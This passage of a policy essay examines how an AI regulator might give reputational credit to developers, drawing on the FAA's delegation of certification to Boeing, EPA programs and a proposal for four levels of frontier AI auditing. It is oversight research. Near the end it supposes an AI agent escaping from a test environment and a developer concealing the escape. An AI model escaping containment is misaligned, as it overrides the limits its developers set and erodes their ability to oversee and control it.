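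Neither evaluation establishes that fewer inspections caused members to pollute more. The problem was in choosing which companies to reward, because a program that companies apply to join will attract those that want recognition. An AI regulator that offered lighter scrutiny to volunteers should expect the same.

### Boeing's power to certify its own aircraft

Aviation is a longer-running example of a regulator trusting a single company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each new aircraft design, and every plane needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery, but the agency delegates part of this work to manufacturers. Under a program it created in 2005, a unit inside Boeing acts on the FAA's behalf. Fox Business' *FAA delegated portions of Boeing's Max Jet review to company* quotes the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, who told Congress in 2019 that "this is not self-certification"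 and that delegation let the FAA make better use of its resources and expertise.

Boeing's record contained warnings well before the 737 MAX entered service. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against the company by 2015. Most were about failures to fix known problems, prevent them from recurring or tell the FAA about them promptly. Boeing settled by paying $12 million and promising reforms, and agreed to pay up to $24 million more if it fell short. Its gross profits over roughly the same period exceeded $80 billion. Boeing kept the powers the FAA had delegated to it. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA reported "undue pressure."

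Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Investigators linked both to MCAS, new flight-control software. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance also did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models. Decades of experience with older 737s, which first entered service in 1968, could not show how the new software would behave.

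The FAA then withdrew some of Boeing's powers and gave them back in stages.

| Date | FAA decision |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Takes over airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX after the crashes |
| 2022 | Takes over certificates for the 787 because of production problems |
| 2024 | Limits 737 MAX production to 38 a month after a panel blows off a plane in flight |
| September 2025 | Lets Boeing issue some certificates, in alternate weeks with the FAA |
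| July 2026 | Lets Boeing issue all 737 MAX and 787 certificates again |

A fault in a design the FAA had approved caused the crashes. Taking over the certificates did not directly address this, because checking that each plane matched the approved design would not have exposed the fault. The agency has since been more careful with designs. When it approved another version, the 737 MAX-7, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other new, complex or critical areas.

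The FAA had better evidence for restoring the certificates than months without incident. Its inspectors and Boeing's staff took turns certifying planes, so it could compare what each group found. In its July announcement, the FAA (2026) reported comparable findings over eight months. If Boeing's staff had been overlooking defects, they should have found fewer than the inspectors did. But they knew about the comparison and may have been more careful than usual while it lasted. The FAA could test for this by rechecking randomly chosen planes after Boeing's staff have certified them.

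It is less clear that the FAA would notice if Boeing's work got worse again. The Department of Transportation inspector general's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that those processes were not effective. In November 2026, the inspector general opened another audit, this time of how the agency oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

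Fines are still small. Boeing's penalty for 737 production and safety violations was far below the price of one jet (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*). The limit on production gave the FAA much more influence, because Boeing had to satisfy the agency before it could build more planes. The limit had risen to 47 a month by the summer (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Although Boeing can again certify its own jets as airworthy, it still has to pass an FAA audit before it can deliver planes from a new 737 production line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

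### Four levels of audit for AI companies

No AI regulator has an inspection system like the FAA's, but *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, describes what one might look like. Auditors would examine a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. They would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft or tampering, and wider social harms such as addiction. Each audit would have one of four assurance levels, indicating how confident the auditors can be in their conclusions.

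| Level | Duration | What the auditors can do | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Test one system, with some internal information about it | Yes |
| 2. Moderate | Months or longer | Repeat some of the company's own tests and compare its practices with its policies | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| 3. High | Several years | Inspect every model's inner workings and look into any area of concern | No |
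| 4. Very high | Continuous | Detect active attempts to deceive them | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach the second soon. They would choose the level based on how much harm a mistaken audit could do and how strong the company's incentives are to cut corners, and they would not lower it for a good record.

Regulators have a good reason not to move trusted developers down an audit level. Audits at the first two levels can find honest mistakes but are unlikely to uncover fraud, so a regulator that did this would give up the checks most likely to reveal that its trust was misplaced.

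The proposal offers a safer way to save time. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance at intervals and use the findings for several releases. A new release or serious incident would trigger its own review, and automated monitoring would check for changes between reviews. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse if they stopped being true. Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The inspector general's reports on the FAA show why such oversight is needed.

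### Rules for giving credit

Suppose an AI regulator nevertheless wants to give some reputational credit. Five rules could limit the damage if it trusts the wrong developer.

One way to credit a developer's good record is to let it change the depth or speed of a review but never waive the testing of a model. The safest concession is to review the developer's models sooner. A riskier one is to repeat fewer of the developer's own tests. Suppose a developer submits 100 test results, five of them false. An evaluator who repeats 30 tests chosen at random has an 84% chance of catching at least one false result, but one who repeats only 10 has a 42% chance. If the developer falsified five results in every release, the evaluator repeating 10 tests each time would have an 88% chance of catching at least one within four releases. This might be good enough for tests of minor harms, but not for tests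 of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because three dangerous models could be in use before the evaluator found a false result. An outside body should run those tests on every model that might have that ability.

The second rule is that credit expires. The FAA (2025) renewed Boeing's authorization for three years, which is reasonable for a company whose designs stay in production for decades. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about 21 models in that time. A year would be a more sensible limit for an AI developer, and credit should end sooner if the people or procedures that earned it change. Someone also has to collect fresh evidence before each renewal, or a regulator could keep extending the credit out of habit.

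Third, credit covers only one type of risk. In July 2026 the FAA returned Boeing's power to issue certificates for finished planes, but it still examined the MAX-7's critical design work itself. A developer that has reported its biological tests accurately might earn a quicker check of its next biological results, but no less scrutiny of how it contains agents during hacking tests. Dishonesty should count more widely because, as with the FDA's Application Integrity Policy, a regulator that finds false results in one area has reason to distrust the company's results in others.

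The fourth rule, that credit lapses when capabilities jump, is the hardest to apply. MCAS shows why it is needed, since the FAA treated an aircraft with important new software too much like its predecessors. An AI regulator could end a developer's credit for a given risk when a new model crosses a danger threshold, gains much more autonomy, or scores well above the last version that had a full assessment. But only testing can reveal a jump, so the regulator must run a common set of capability tests on every release, with thorough elicitation, before deciding whether any credit applies. Leading developers would often lose credit for their main models, so credit would mostly speed up reviews of smaller models and minor updates, where the developer's experience is also most relevant.

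Finally, the regulator gives some releases a full review at random, whatever the developer's record. Friesen's result supports this, because firms that might face close inspection at any time can't safely become less careful. If each release has a one-in-five chance of a full review, a developer with seven releases a year has a 79% chance of getting at least one. The regulator should make the draw only after the developer has submitted its model and test results. Otherwise the developer could take more care with releases it knows will get a full review.

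Random full reviews would also show whether the shorter ones work, which nobody knows yet. The regulator could do the short review first, record its decision, and then see whether the full review changes it. But 20 full reviews that found nothing new would be weak evidence that the short review works, just as 20 clean releases are weak evidence that a developer is reliable. The regulator would need to combine results from many developers, and even then it would probably take a long time to learn whether the short review misses rare dangers.

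### Developers without a history

These rules still put newcomers at a disadvantage. The disadvantage is small if credit only moves a company up the queue, and larger if credit also makes each review cheaper. A regulator could reduce it by setting a maximum waiting time for everyone and paying for the extra tests that newcomers need.

A newcomer could also earn credit for its current practices, since auditors can inspect its security, repeat its tests and interview its staff before it releases anything. With public criteria for credit, like those the Federation of American Scientists proposes for early access to powerful models, a new developer would know what it has to demonstrate, and officials would find it harder to favor companies they already know.

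However, a company shouldn't be able to escape close inspection by moving its staff and models into a new subsidiary, because the threat of inspection would then be a much weaker deterrent. A regulator should therefore treat the record of the parent company, and of any executives responsible for past misconduct, as part of a new developer's own. New developers without these connections should face only the ordinary requirements.

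### Harms too large to wait for

Harrington's regulator tightens its scrutiny only after it catches a violation. In the example above, a firm breaks the rules for ten years on average before the regulator catches it. That delay may be tolerable for a small chemical release, but not for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

A regulator can act earlier if it responds to lesser failures, such as skipped tests, late incident reports, unsealed test environments or poor control over who can copy a model. These happen more often than disasters and reveal something about how a company works. The 13 investigations of Boeing concerned failures of this kind. The FAA settled them with a fine in December 2015, the same month a Boeing engineer raised concerns about MCAS depending on a single sensor. If the FAA had also begun inspecting Boeing more closely then, it might still have missed the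 problem, but its staff would have had a better chance of hearing about it.

If regulators respond to lesser failures with closer inspection, companies may hide those failures. The EPA addresses this problem by reducing penalties for firms that find and disclose their own violations, if they meet certain conditions. An AI regulator could also be more lenient with developers that disclose failures. For example, if an agent escaped from a test, the regulator would inspect how the developer contains agents. If the developer had concealed the escape instead of promptly reporting it, the regulator would also inspect everything else the developer had reported.

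Future scrutiny deters a company only if the company cares enough about the future. Scholz, in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, makes this one of the conditions for cooperation between firms and regulators, along with enforcement that is both "vengeful and forgiving." The credit rating agencies failed for the same reason, since their gains from lenient ratings outweighed what they expected to lose later. An AI developer that believes its next model will decide the race with its rivals may accept years of close inspection in order to release first. To stop it, a regulator would need the power to block that release, and would need test results from the model itself to justify doing so.
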